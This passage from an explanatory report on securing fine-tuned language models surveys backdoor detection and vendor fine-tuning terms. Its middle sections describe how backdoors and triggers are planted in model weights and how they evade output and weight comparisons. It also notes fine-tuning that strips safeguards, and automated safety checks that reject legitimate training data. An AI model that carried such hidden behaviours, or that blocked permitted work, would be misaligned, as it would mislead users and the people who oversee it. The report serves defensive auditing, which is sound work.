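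A publisher can sign a list of training datasets that leaves one out, and a downloader usually has no way to notice. The insurer's records of its own training runs are more dependable because its training system can produce them automatically, although an intruder who controls that system could falsify them. The model signing format had no standard fields for training data when Maruseac and colleagues introduced it in June 2025, but they planned to add them later.

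### Tracing lineage from the model itself

Because records can be missing or wrong, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's ancestry can be detected from the model itself. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron family, for which public documents identify the starting weights. NVIDIA built some of these models from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from its own weights. The researchers used two tools. Cisco's compares weights, while VAIL's runs each model on fixed text and compares patterns in the output. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many of those belonged to the Qwen family.

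| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of similar models, Cisco's tool | Qwen share of similar models, VAIL's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools put the three groups in the order expected from the documents, so traces of a base model can survive further training and release under a new name. The evidence is much weaker for any single model. Of the 15 models that Cisco's tool found most similar to each Qwen-based Nemotron, an average of about three were Qwen, compared with about two expected by chance. The Qwen share for individual models ranged from 7% to 33% both among the Qwen-based models and among those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so this measure alone could not show which group a model belonged to.

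VAIL's higher figure for models built on NVIDIA's own weights may reflect training on text generated by Qwen, but the study could not confirm this. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, not proof of descent. If a seller says its insurance model comes from Llama but the tools place it among Qwen models, the insurer should ask for documents. Weight comparison also requires knowing the true base model, because subtracting the wrong model's weights gives misleading results.

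### Behavioural testing without the trigger

Behavioural testing, which means sending prompts to a model and examining its replies, is likely to miss a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about four years.

Guessing the general type of trigger may not help a tester find a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a model trained to respond to references to one specific RFC (a numbered document about internet standards). References to any other RFC also activated the backdoor, but references to ISO or NIST standards in the same form did not. A tester who tried various technical citations could easily have missed it.

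In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) looked for a way to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger. They planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding each reply back in as the next prompt exposed backdoors in 19.2% of the combinations and in five of the six models, because the text drifted towards the fine-tuning data.

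If each starting prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 prompts would miss a backdoor only 1.4% of the time. But the method never triggered the backdoor in one of the six models, so the chance clearly depends on the model. The planted replies also contained obviously malicious text that software could search for. A backdoor that made the insurer's letters misstate a deadline would be much harder to recognise, even if the test triggered it.

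### Comparing weights before and after tuning

Someone who has the model's starting point can examine what training changed. For each matrix, the change is

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites this as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern v in the matrix's input and adds one pattern u to its output, with strength σ. The terms with the largest σ are the main changes. A rank-16 LoRA adapter has at most 16 terms per matrix, so it is easier to examine.

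*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) turns these patterns into a monitor. The monitor uses the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model runs, it measures how closely the model's internal activity matches each pattern, records the range that normal prompts produce, and flags anything outside that range. Across nine backdoor set-ups, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered replies and flagged fewer than 1% of normal inputs.

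This method raises the alarm when an attacker uses the trigger, not before deployment. False alarms are more common at first, while the software is still learning the normal range. The nth normal prompt has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for any one pattern. A 32-layer model has 1,280 patterns to watch, so the chance of a false alarm on that prompt is at most about 2,560/n, which falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The actual chance should be lower because many patterns rise and fall together.

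Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models whose developers had used unlearning to remove a topic. The monitor detected between 36% and 95% of questions about the removed topics, and the researchers partly restored the hazardous knowledge removed from one model. These topics were broader than one customer's letters, but the result is another reason for the insurer to retrain instead of relying on unlearning.

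### Finding the trigger or the hidden behaviour

Other methods try to find a backdoor before anyone uses it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the weight changes in a model's early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores were nearly useless, because any two fine-tunes of the same base tend to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore made several clean fine-tunes for comparison and calculated

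z = (s − m) / d

where s is the token's score in the suspect model, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean ones. The token with the highest z is the best candidate for part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar's procedure identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test backdoors, which makes the result more convincing. However, the two models had fewer than 400 million parameters, their task was artificial, and attackers who knew the method could defeat it. Finding the trigger also did not make the model safe, because the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value. An insurer that found a trigger this way should discard the tuned model.

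In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked mainly for a backdoor's hidden behaviour rather than its trigger. They tested several ways of comparing a tuned model with its base, known as model diffing, on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method compared weights, internal activity or output probabilities and produced ranked lists of tokens. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

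The best method took the main patterns in the weight change and estimated how the model's later layers would turn each one into output. It put a telling token in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Half of the 12 settings used backdoors trained to leave little trace on ordinary prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues use this score to compare methods, not as a detection rate, because they knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to recognise the word unaided, and although "whale" would stand out in an insurer's model, a word like "deadline" would not.

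They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal replies. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models. Khilar included decoy phrases to guard against this. For the insurer, the name of a common policy could top the list simply because it appears in thousands of letters. Staff would need to run the model with and without each suspicious phrase to see whether the phrase changed the model's behaviour.

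### Reading changes against what the team asked for

Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, so a reviewer also needs to know which changes the team wanted. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model as the reviewer and gave it a short description of the intended change and a one-page summary of the tokens most affected by fine-tuning. The backdoor made a 270-million-parameter model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. For comparison, the reviewer also read a summary of how the base and tuned models' outputs differed on six ordinary tasks.

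| Backdoored models | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Tuned with LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

When the description said the new address was intentional, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 fully tuned models from its weights. It also wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. If one model in 100 were backdoored, about 28% of the warnings would be correct. That is acceptable for an insurer that reviews a few models a year, but a hub checking thousands would need a second test. The reviewer missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address.

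Comparing outputs seems the better choice for an insurer that uses LoRA, but Petrowitsch and colleagues found that some backdoors evade output comparison and others evade weight comparison. No method they tested resisted both kinds of evasion. The insurer should therefore compare both outputs and weights on the same model. It could also fine-tune the base model a few times on letters from trusted sources to learn what normal changes look like, then check any run that includes a new contractor's letters against them.

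### Screening adapters from third parties

An adapter stores the change to the base model, so screening software can examine that change directly. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tested this on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B and reports 97% accuracy with fewer than 2% false positives. Labelling every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate, so the improvement is real but smaller than the 97% figure makes it seem.

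This approach needs examples of poisoned adapters to learn from, and Bulut's reviewer had none. It may also work less well on larger models, such as the insurer's, which has 8 billion parameters. Khilar cites earlier research in which a detection score fell from a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion (guessing would score 0.5). The detection threshold did not carry over between those models either, so the insurer would have to calibrate any such tool on its own base model.

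CrowdStrike published its two-stage check for adapters on 16 November 2026. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also evaluates two complementary ways to detect backdoored adapters. Anyone buying a screening product should ask for its results on adapters for the base model they use, including how often it flags clean adapters.

### Why an untrusted base model is harder to check

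Weight comparison requires a starting point that the organisation trusts. Suppose a base model's weights are C + P, where C is the clean part and P is a backdoor planted by the publisher. If the insurer's tuning adds T, the tuned weights are C + P + T. Subtracting the base leaves only T, so the comparison misses the backdoor even though it is still in the model. The comparison also misses dormant behaviour, because the attacker prepared it in the base before the insurer began training.

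| Model to check | Starting point | What weight comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's own tuned model | The base model it downloaded | What its training changed |
| A third party's adapter | The official base model | Everything the adapter adds |
| A third party's fully tuned model | The official base model, if known | Intended and hidden changes mixed together |
| A publisher's original base model | Usually none | Very little |

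When Zhong and Raghunathan ran their method without subtracting a base model, it detected every backdoor in some models but did little better than chance in others.

Khilar describes proofs that, in certain networks, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test could detect. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, which a publisher can do but a contractor who only adds letters to the training data cannot. The networks in the proofs are also much simpler than language models, so it is unclear how far the results apply in practice.

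### Microsoft's scanner for base models

Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors without needing a trusted earlier version of the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the planted examples particularly well. The scanner gives the model only the chat markers that normally come before a user's message, then collects its output under 510 different generation settings. The output often includes planted examples, trigger included, and the scanner searches it for recurring phrases.

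The scanner adds each candidate phrase to ordinary prompts and calculates

L = γA + δH + ζD

A measures how much attention the rest of the prompt gives to the phrase, H measures the model's uncertainty about its reply, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal reply. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three measures. A trigger tends to make all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to the attacker's reply. The scanner keeps the ten phrases with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

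A backdoor check does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token worked about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, including 10 of the 12 based on Llama-3.1-8B. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

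The 41 models varied in size and training method, but all had essentially the same backdoor, with the same trigger and hostile sentence. The result therefore gives little information about other backdoor designs. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, so the tests do not cover backdoors from poisoned text in a model's original training data. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

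Triggers based on a subject instead of a fixed phrase are probably harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central idea on a backdoor related to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to it. The paper did not test the complete scanner, which uses chat markers and many more generation settings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried another approach. Even when they knew what the backdoor did, they could reconstruct subject-based triggers in toy examples but failed in more realistic ones.

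The insurer should scan a base model before spending time on training. Scanning the tuned model as well could reveal examples that someone planted among the letters. But the scanner extracts memorised training text, so its output may include real customers' details, and staff would have to protect that output as carefully as the letters.

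## What changes when a vendor supplies or tunes the model

Most checks on a model's weights require a copy of them, which a company that buys from a vendor may never have. But the vendor takes on other work, such as securing the training machines. The table compares four arrangements: open weights that the insurer tunes itself (A), open weights that a vendor tunes (B), a closed model that its vendor tunes (C) and a closed model without tuning (D).

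| Task | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the base model | Insurer | Vendor picks the catalogue; insurer decides what to trust | Vendor | Vendor |
| Check the training data | Insurer | Insurer; some vendors screen for harmful content | Insurer; some vendors screen for harmful content | No training data |
| Secure the training machines | Insurer | Vendor | Vendor | No tuning |
| Hold the insurer's text | Insurer | Insurer and vendor | Insurer and vendor | Insurer; vendor receives prompts |
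| Test the model | Insurer | Insurer; some vendors add a safety test | Insurer; some vendors add a safety test | Vendor in general; insurer for its own task |
| Inspect the weights | Insurer | Vendor, and the insurer if it can download them | Vendor | Vendor |
| Run filters and watch for misuse | Insurer | Whoever runs the tuned model | Vendor, under its own rules | Vendor, under its own rules |
| Patch the serving software | Insurer | Whoever runs the tuned model | Vendor | Vendor |
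| Control users and connected systems | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

### Vetting the base model and securing the machines

Under arrangement B, the insurer avoids opening unknown model files on its own machines. However, a model in a vendor's catalogue may still be unsafe. Google's and Microsoft's catalogues have both included models published under abandoned account names that an outsider could claim. Together AI, which hosts open models for other companies, says that it serves the version the author published, so customers would also get any backdoor the author planted.

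Together runs the models on its own machines, so a base model's publisher cannot see customers' requests. A publisher who had built the model to steal training data would therefore need another way to send prompts to the tuned version, such as a form on the insurer's website.

The insurer has to do the vetting again if it brings its own starting model. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, customers can start from a Hugging Face checkpoint if it has the same architecture as a supported model. A backdoored copy of Llama has the same architecture as the original, so this rule does not exclude it.

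The vendor secures and updates the data loaders, training libraries and hardware. The insurer's engineers still need client software and access keys to start jobs, so software like the malicious LiteLLM releases could steal those keys from an engineer's computer. A thief could then query the tuned model or copy the training file without attacking the vendor.

### What happens in a managed fine-tuning job

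The insurer puts its letters in a text file, one example per line, and uploads the file to cloud storage that the service can read. For 40,000 letters, the file would be about 80 megabytes. The vendor trains the model on its own machines, which the insurer never logs in to.

According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer who tunes Gemini, Google's closed model family, gets back an endpoint, which is an address where the customer's software sends prompts. If the customer tunes an open model, Google writes the tuned weights to the customer's storage in safetensors format, and the customer can run them elsewhere.

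The other main services have different terms. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* covers Bedrock, a model service from Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft sells tuning through its Foundry platform. Fireworks AI's *Secure Training* gives the terms of a smaller company that specialises in tuning and serving models.

| Service | Training file after the job | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock | The service keeps no copy | The vendor stores and runs it |
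| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Stays in the customer's cloud storage | The vendor runs it behind an endpoint |
| Google Cloud, open models | Stays in the customer's cloud storage | The customer receives the weights |
| Microsoft, Foundry | Stays until the customer deletes it | The vendor stores it for that customer, who can delete it |
| Fireworks AI, managed training | Stays until the customer deletes it | The vendor keeps intermediate checkpoints for 30 days |

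Deleting the training file leaves the checkpoints made from it in place. Google saves one checkpoint per pass for open models, up to ten, so three passes would leave the insurer with three sets of weights in its storage. With Gemini, each saved checkpoint has its own endpoint unless the customer asks for only the last one. The insurer needs to restrict and delete these early versions as well.

A vendor's promise of "zero data retention" may not cover training files. Together AI turns this setting on for new customers, so it does not store their prompts or the model's replies. But it keeps files uploaded for fine-tuning until the customer deletes them.

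Fireworks offers two ways to avoid leaving a dataset on its systems. It can read the file from the customer's own storage during training, or the customer can convert the text to tokens and send them in batches. Fireworks can still read the text with either method, since anyone with the model's tokeniser can turn tokens back into text. Both methods shorten the time a copy stays on Fireworks' systems, so a later intruder would find less to steal. Fireworks still keeps checkpoints and logs for 30 days unless the customer asks it to delete them sooner.

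### Encryption and isolation between customers

By default, AWS encrypts tuned models with a key that customers can't see or manage, and they can't audit its use. Customers who supply their own key instead can log Bedrock's requests to use it and withdraw access at any time, after which Bedrock can no longer open the model. Microsoft, Google and Fireworks also support customers' own keys.

A customer's encryption key protects stored copies of the letters and lets the insurer cut off access when it leaves the vendor. But the vendor's machines must decrypt the letters to train on them, so an attacker who controls a running training machine could still read them.

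Isolation on a shared service means preventing one customer from reaching another's data. AWS tunes a private copy of the base model for each customer, and an older paper from Google Cloud describes running each customer's tuning jobs in a separate project. Microsoft promises that other customers and OpenAI cannot see a customer's training data, and that only the customer who tuned a model can use it.

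Customers can't inspect these internal barriers, so they have to rely on the vendor's word and on outside auditors. They do control one check if they choose to have Fireworks read files from their own storage. Fireworks identifies itself with a short-lived token containing the customer's account number, and the customer's cloud can reject tokens issued for any other account. This protects the stored file but not the copy in memory on Fireworks' machines. The check isn't available for files in Google's storage.

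### Screening the data and testing the result

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks for tuned models of the GPT-4 generation. Before training, software scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm, and the job fails if any of this content is above a set severity. After training, the service holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many replies are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail these checks.

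Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the vendor hosts the model. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made both ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI tuned on its own service, and the open-weight Llama-2-Chat answer most harmful requests. Microsoft's checks address this kind of damage, and under arrangement A the insurer would have to build its own. But Microsoft does not publish how often harmful models pass its checks.

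The checks can also reject legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed after the software flagged violence 70 times in a validation file. The organisation needed those examples to train a classifier, and Microsoft had already allowed it to change the filters on its deployed models. The insurer could have the same problem with letters about assaults.

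Microsoft's four categories do not cover a memorised policy number, a letter with the wrong deadline or code with a security flaw. The simulated conversations are also unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. Passing both checks is useful evidence that tuning has not badly weakened the model's refusals, but very weak evidence that nobody poisoned the data.

Vendors also filter prompts and replies after deployment. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) says that customers with an approved business need can adjust four groups of filter settings for two of Amazon's closed models, but not the controls that protect children and privacy. An insurer that exports a tuned open model loses the vendor's filters and has to supply its own.

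### Which closed models customers can still tune

OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers tune its models themselves. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded those who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers won't be able to start new tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

Google is still adding to the closed models that customers can tune. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026. Google released several newer Gemini 4 models that month without announcing tuning for them.

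Amazon offers tuning for its own Nova models. AWS also lists Claude 3 Haiku for tuning, though Anthropic released that model in 2024 and has long since released better ones. Anyone who wants to tune it should first check that AWS still accepts new jobs.

Microsoft runs its own copies of OpenAI's models, so the end of OpenAI's tuning service does not automatically end tuning on Foundry. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still expanding tuning for o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had scheduled for removal from its own service on 23 October. A customer starting now should ask Microsoft how long it will keep the base model available and let customers tune it.

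Arrangement B offers a wider choice of models. Google's managed service supports more than 20 open models, including versions of Gemma 4, Qwen 3.8 and Llama 3.1. Amazon added 12 models to SageMaker AI in March (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). An insurer that wants to tune a recent model often has to choose one with open weights, even when it would prefer a vendor to do the tuning.

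### What stays with the organisation

The insurer remains responsible for deciding whether it may use its customers' letters for training and for checking that they are accurate. A vendor can screen 40,000 letters for violent content without checking whether one department misled people about flood cover. The vendor also doesn't know which contractor wrote which example, so the insurer still has to track sources.

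Memorisation also remains the insurer's problem. AWS warns that tuned models can repeat their training data and tells customers to remove confidential information before tuning. If a customer trains on confidential data by mistake, AWS recommends deleting the model, cleaning the data and training again. The insurer would need the same remedy under arrangement A.

The insurer also decides who can query the model. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* makes customers responsible for securing access to the model, the training jobs and the data files. Microsoft monitors for breaches of its own rules, such as repeated attempts to produce harmful content. A motor claims handler who gets the model to reproduce a colleague's injury letter breaks the insurer's rules but may look like an ordinary user to Microsoft.

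The same applies to connected systems. If the model can approve payments, a misleading claim letter or a backdoor could cause a payment under any of the four arrangements. The vendor cannot tell which payments are legitimate, so the insurer has to limit the amounts and require a person to approve the larger ones.

### Where the data goes

Under arrangements B and C, the vendor receives the training letters. If it runs the tuned model, as it always does under C and D, it also receives the facts of each new claim. The main vendors promise not to train their own models on this data without permission, but they may store it or let staff read it.

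Microsoft's monitoring software can select a sample of suspicious prompts and replies for review. Other AI models usually review these, but authorised employees may read some of the text, which could plausibly include a letter about a violent assault. For services in the European Economic Area, those employees are also based there. Customers can apply for an exemption from human review, though Microsoft may ask them to accept human review again if it detects serious abuse.

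Buying one company's model through another can add a second set of rules. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Google logs prompts, files and replies for OpenAI's main models for up to 30 days, and stores these logs in the United States by default. A customer who wants no logs must get OpenAI's approval through Google, even if OpenAI has already approved the same request on its own service. A European insurer could therefore store injury details in the United States without realising that this is the default.

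Together offers some models that another provider runs. It forwards customers' prompts to that provider, whose privacy terms then apply. Customers can use these models only if they let Together store prompts, so the storage setting can affect both where the data goes and how long a copy remains.

### When a vendor's defences fail

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, isolation between customers failed. The attackers reached other customers' content by uploading datasets, as any user could. The workers they broke into displayed datasets and did not train models, so the breach is not direct evidence about Bedrock or Foundry, but managed tuning services also process many customers' files on shared infrastructure. The breach shows why a promise that other customers cannot see the data depends on the permissions of the programs that handle it. If the insurer had used the same vendor, its own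 careful access controls would not have stopped an attacker who came in through another customer's upload.

A breach at a vendor can reach many organisations at once, which makes the vendor a more attractive target. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 insurers has a 5% yearly chance of a breach when it runs its own pipeline. On average, 50 would have a breach each year. If they all used a vendor with a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach that exposed every customer, the average would fall to five a year, but all 1,000 would be exposed together about once in 200 years.

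In this example, each insurer would be safer with the vendor, but a regulator might worry more about the whole industry failing on the same day. The example also understates the risk the insurer keeps, because the insurer still holds the original letters and the keys to the vendor's service. Buying reduces the total risk only if it removes more risk from the insurer's own systems than the vendor adds.

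### When a vendor changes or withdraws a model

The vendor of a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. It can also withdraw a model that a customer depends on. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions on 14 January 2027. Every fine-tuned version of these models ends on the same day.

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. These customers got three months, and OpenAI gives no reason in its list for the shorter notice. In an earlier round listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers with tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had six months before the shutdown on 23 October.

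The end of the tuning service makes the January shutdown harder to handle. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January could use the result for less than two weeks. OpenAI recommends replacing it with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, but customers can't start new tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform after 6 January. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep an old model running.

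A Google customer described similar trouble in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a post on Google's developer forum. The customer was running tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro models in production and expected them to shut down on 17 June 2026, but no Gemini 3 model supported tuning at the time of the post. Google Cloud introduced tuning for two smaller Gemini 3 models around the expected shutdown date, but only as a preview.

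The insurer can't move a tuned Gemini or GPT model to another vendor, because the tuning works only with weights that the vendor keeps. It can move its cleaned letters and its test set, so it should store both outside the vendor's service. An indemnity, in which a vendor agrees to cover certain losses, would not restore access to a withdrawn model. Under arrangement A, or under B with exported weights, the insurer can keep using the same model for as long as it is willing to maintain it.

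### When nobody outside the vendor can examine the weights

Under arrangements C and D, the insurer can't compare weights, run Microsoft's backdoor scanner or check a hash. It can still compare the tuned model's replies with the base model's, a method that exposed most of the backdoored LoRA models in Bulut's experiment. But it has no second method if a backdoor evades that comparison.

Investigation after an incident is also harder. The insurer can't make its own frozen copy of a closed model, so if the vendor removes the model during a dispute about a bad letter, the insurer may be unable to reproduce the error. A vendor's safeguards may also block the analysis of attack logs, as Hugging Face discovered.

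Closed weights also protect the insurer from some attackers. Someone who steals an adapter can extract letters from it in private, but someone who steals an access key for a closed model has to send prompts through the vendor, which can log them and cut off access.

### Choosing between a vendor's defences and the organisation's own control

Using a vendor makes most sense when an organisation would otherwise run its pipeline badly. Many downloads of Transformers, for example, were still of vulnerable versions long after Hugging Face released a fix. A large vendor has staff to patch such software, and Microsoft requires its human reviewers to use secure computers and get approval each time they read a customer's data. Few insurers could provide the same staffing and controls for a single letter-writing model.

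An insurer that controls its own systems can block every outbound connection, scan the weights, delete a checkpoint on the day a customer asks, and refuse an update that would make its letters worse. An organisation that doesn't scan its models or patch its servers gets little benefit from this control. One that doesn't know which of its models are open-weight is probably better off with a vendor for now.

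Sensitive data doesn't automatically favour in-house tuning. If the insurer already keeps its claims system with a cloud company, tuning with the same company adds another service and more copies of the letters but no new outside party, whereas sending them to a separate specialist would add one. In-house tuning has a clearer advantage when the insurer runs its claims system on its own hardware, has engineers who already maintain similar machines, and needs the model to behave consistently for years.

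Arrangement B allows a compromise in which the insurer replaces the names and details in its letters with invented ones, has a vendor tune an open model on the altered letters, then downloads the weights and runs the model on its own systems. The vendor would secure the most complicated machines and never receive a real claim, and it could not withdraw the finished model. The insurer would still have to vet the base model, run its own filters and patch the serving software. Before uploading the file, it would also have to check that no real details remained.

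## How security frameworks and contracts divide the work

Security frameworks assign protective tasks to each party, and contracts and licences largely determine who pays when a party fails to do its tasks. The main frameworks differ on who is accountable for a fine-tuned open-weight model, and the usual licences leave the user with almost no claim against the model's publisher.

### Shared responsibility in cloud computing and AI

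A company that runs all its software in its own building is responsible for all of its security. When it moves to a cloud provider, the provider generally secures what it supplies, leaving the customer to secure whatever it adds. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains that how much of the work moves to the provider depends on the type of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computers and installs its own software. With platform as a service (PaaS), the customer builds applications using tools that the provider maintains. With software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses a finished application.

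This works well in ordinary cloud computing because it is usually clear which party failed. The provider is at fault if a thief takes a disk from the data centre, and the customer is at fault if one of its employees makes a private folder public.

Responsibility for a model's behaviour is harder to divide. Suppose the insurer's model drafts a letter with the wrong deadline for an appeal. The base model may contain a backdoor, a contractor may have planted examples in the training letters, or the customer's email may have included a misleading instruction. The publisher, the insurer and the customer all influenced the output, and no one can tell from the letter alone which of them caused the error.

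According to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the model's provider tends to blame the configuration for such failures, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application's developers blame the model. Several organisations have published frameworks to settle in advance who is responsible.

### AWS's scopes and Microsoft's layers

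AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts projects by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns. Scope 1 is a public AI service, such as a chat website, and Scope 2 is a business application with AI features. In Scope 3, an organisation builds its own application on an existing model. In Scope 4 it fine-tunes an existing model, and in Scope 5 it trains one from scratch.

AWS's matrix puts the insurer in Scope 4 whether it tunes open weights itself (arrangement A), has a vendor tune them (B) or tunes a closed model through its vendor (C). AWS also puts customisation on its managed Bedrock service in Scope 4. If the insurer builds its letter-writing application on an untuned closed model (D), it is in Scope 3. An insurer that patches its own training servers therefore gets the same scope as one that only uploads a file. The matrix helps an organisation set priorities, but it does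 not divide the work between AWS and the customer. CoSAI notes that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model for AI by May 2026.

For Scope 4, AWS recommends leaving personal data out of training and supplying it through retrieval when someone uses the model. It also recommends classifying a tuned model at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it, and letting only people cleared for that level query it. Under this rule, if the insurer trained on even one letter with a medical diagnosis, the whole model would become as restricted as a medical file, and motor claims handlers could no longer use it. This would push the insurer towards separate adapters or letters with invented details.

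Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers: the platform, which runs the model; the application, which connects it to data and other software; and usage, which covers what people do with it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for securing it. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which Microsoft labels "BYO model" (bring your own), the customer secures its models, data and applications. Under platform as a service (PaaS) and software as a service (SaaS), Microsoft builds safety systems into its services, while the customer remains responsible for how people use those services.

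Arrangement A on rented servers falls under IaaS, and B and C fall under PaaS. Microsoft's rule works well for tasks such as patching a server, but it has a gap when the fault came with the model. The insurer didn't train the base model, so by this rule the publisher should answer for a backdoor in it. But Microsoft divides responsibility only between the provider and the customer, which leaves out the publisher when the insurer downloads a model from a third party. The insurer then has to deal with the backdoor.

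Microsoft recommends that organisations start with SaaS products such as its own Copilot, move to PaaS only if those are inadequate, and build custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science, security and privacy. Microsoft benefits from this advice because it sells both SaaS and PaaS, but the advice is still reasonable for an organisation that struggles to keep its servers updated.

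### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI adds the model's provider as a separate party. Its five layers are business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Each component in these layers should have exactly one accountable party, who answers for the result. Other parties, such as an application developer, may be responsible for doing the work or may support it.

For managed platforms, which cover B and C, CoSAI makes the customer responsible for managing training data, evaluating models and deciding how to fine-tune them. The provider supplies the model catalogue, the computing infrastructure and basic filters. This division closely matches how the main managed tuning services work.

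CoSAI contradicts itself about arrangement A. It uses running Llama or Mistral on rented servers as an example of IaaS, and gives the customer "complete responsibility for model safety and security", including choosing the model and checking its licence. But its table of platform components makes the model provider accountable, and the application developer responsible, for fine-tuning and customisation. That division fits arrangement C, where the vendor tunes its own model. Under arrangement A, it would make Meta accountable for a training run it did not perform, on letters it has never seen.

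The contradiction would disappear if fine-tuning made the insurer a model provider. CoSAI's definition of that role includes organisations that tune models, but it goes on to describe those that significantly modify models "for distribution", and the insurer keeps its model in-house. An organisation that fine-tunes a model for internal use does not fit CoSAI's definition of an application developer either, because that definition covers developers who use a model unmodified or customise it lightly, for example by writing prompts or adding retrieval.

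CoSAI's summary table doesn't clearly divide responsibility under IaaS. It marks every layer as both "customer-owned", defined as full accountability for the customer, and "provider-managed", defined as the provider owning and operating that layer. Another table assigns a model's built-in guardrails to the model provider under IaaS, PaaS and SaaS, but an organisation that fine-tunes open weights can weaken those guardrails without the publisher knowing.

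Under arrangement A, the insurer should make itself accountable for the tuned model. Only the insurer can see the training data, test the result and withdraw the model, so no other party could fulfil that responsibility. The publisher can still reasonably be accountable for what it released and for documenting known weaknesses.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a much more detailed list of security measures. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One domain, with 13 controls, covers the security of models, including protection of weights and defences against poisoning. Other parts of the list call for a bill of materials for services and for tests of how the organisation responds to AI incidents.

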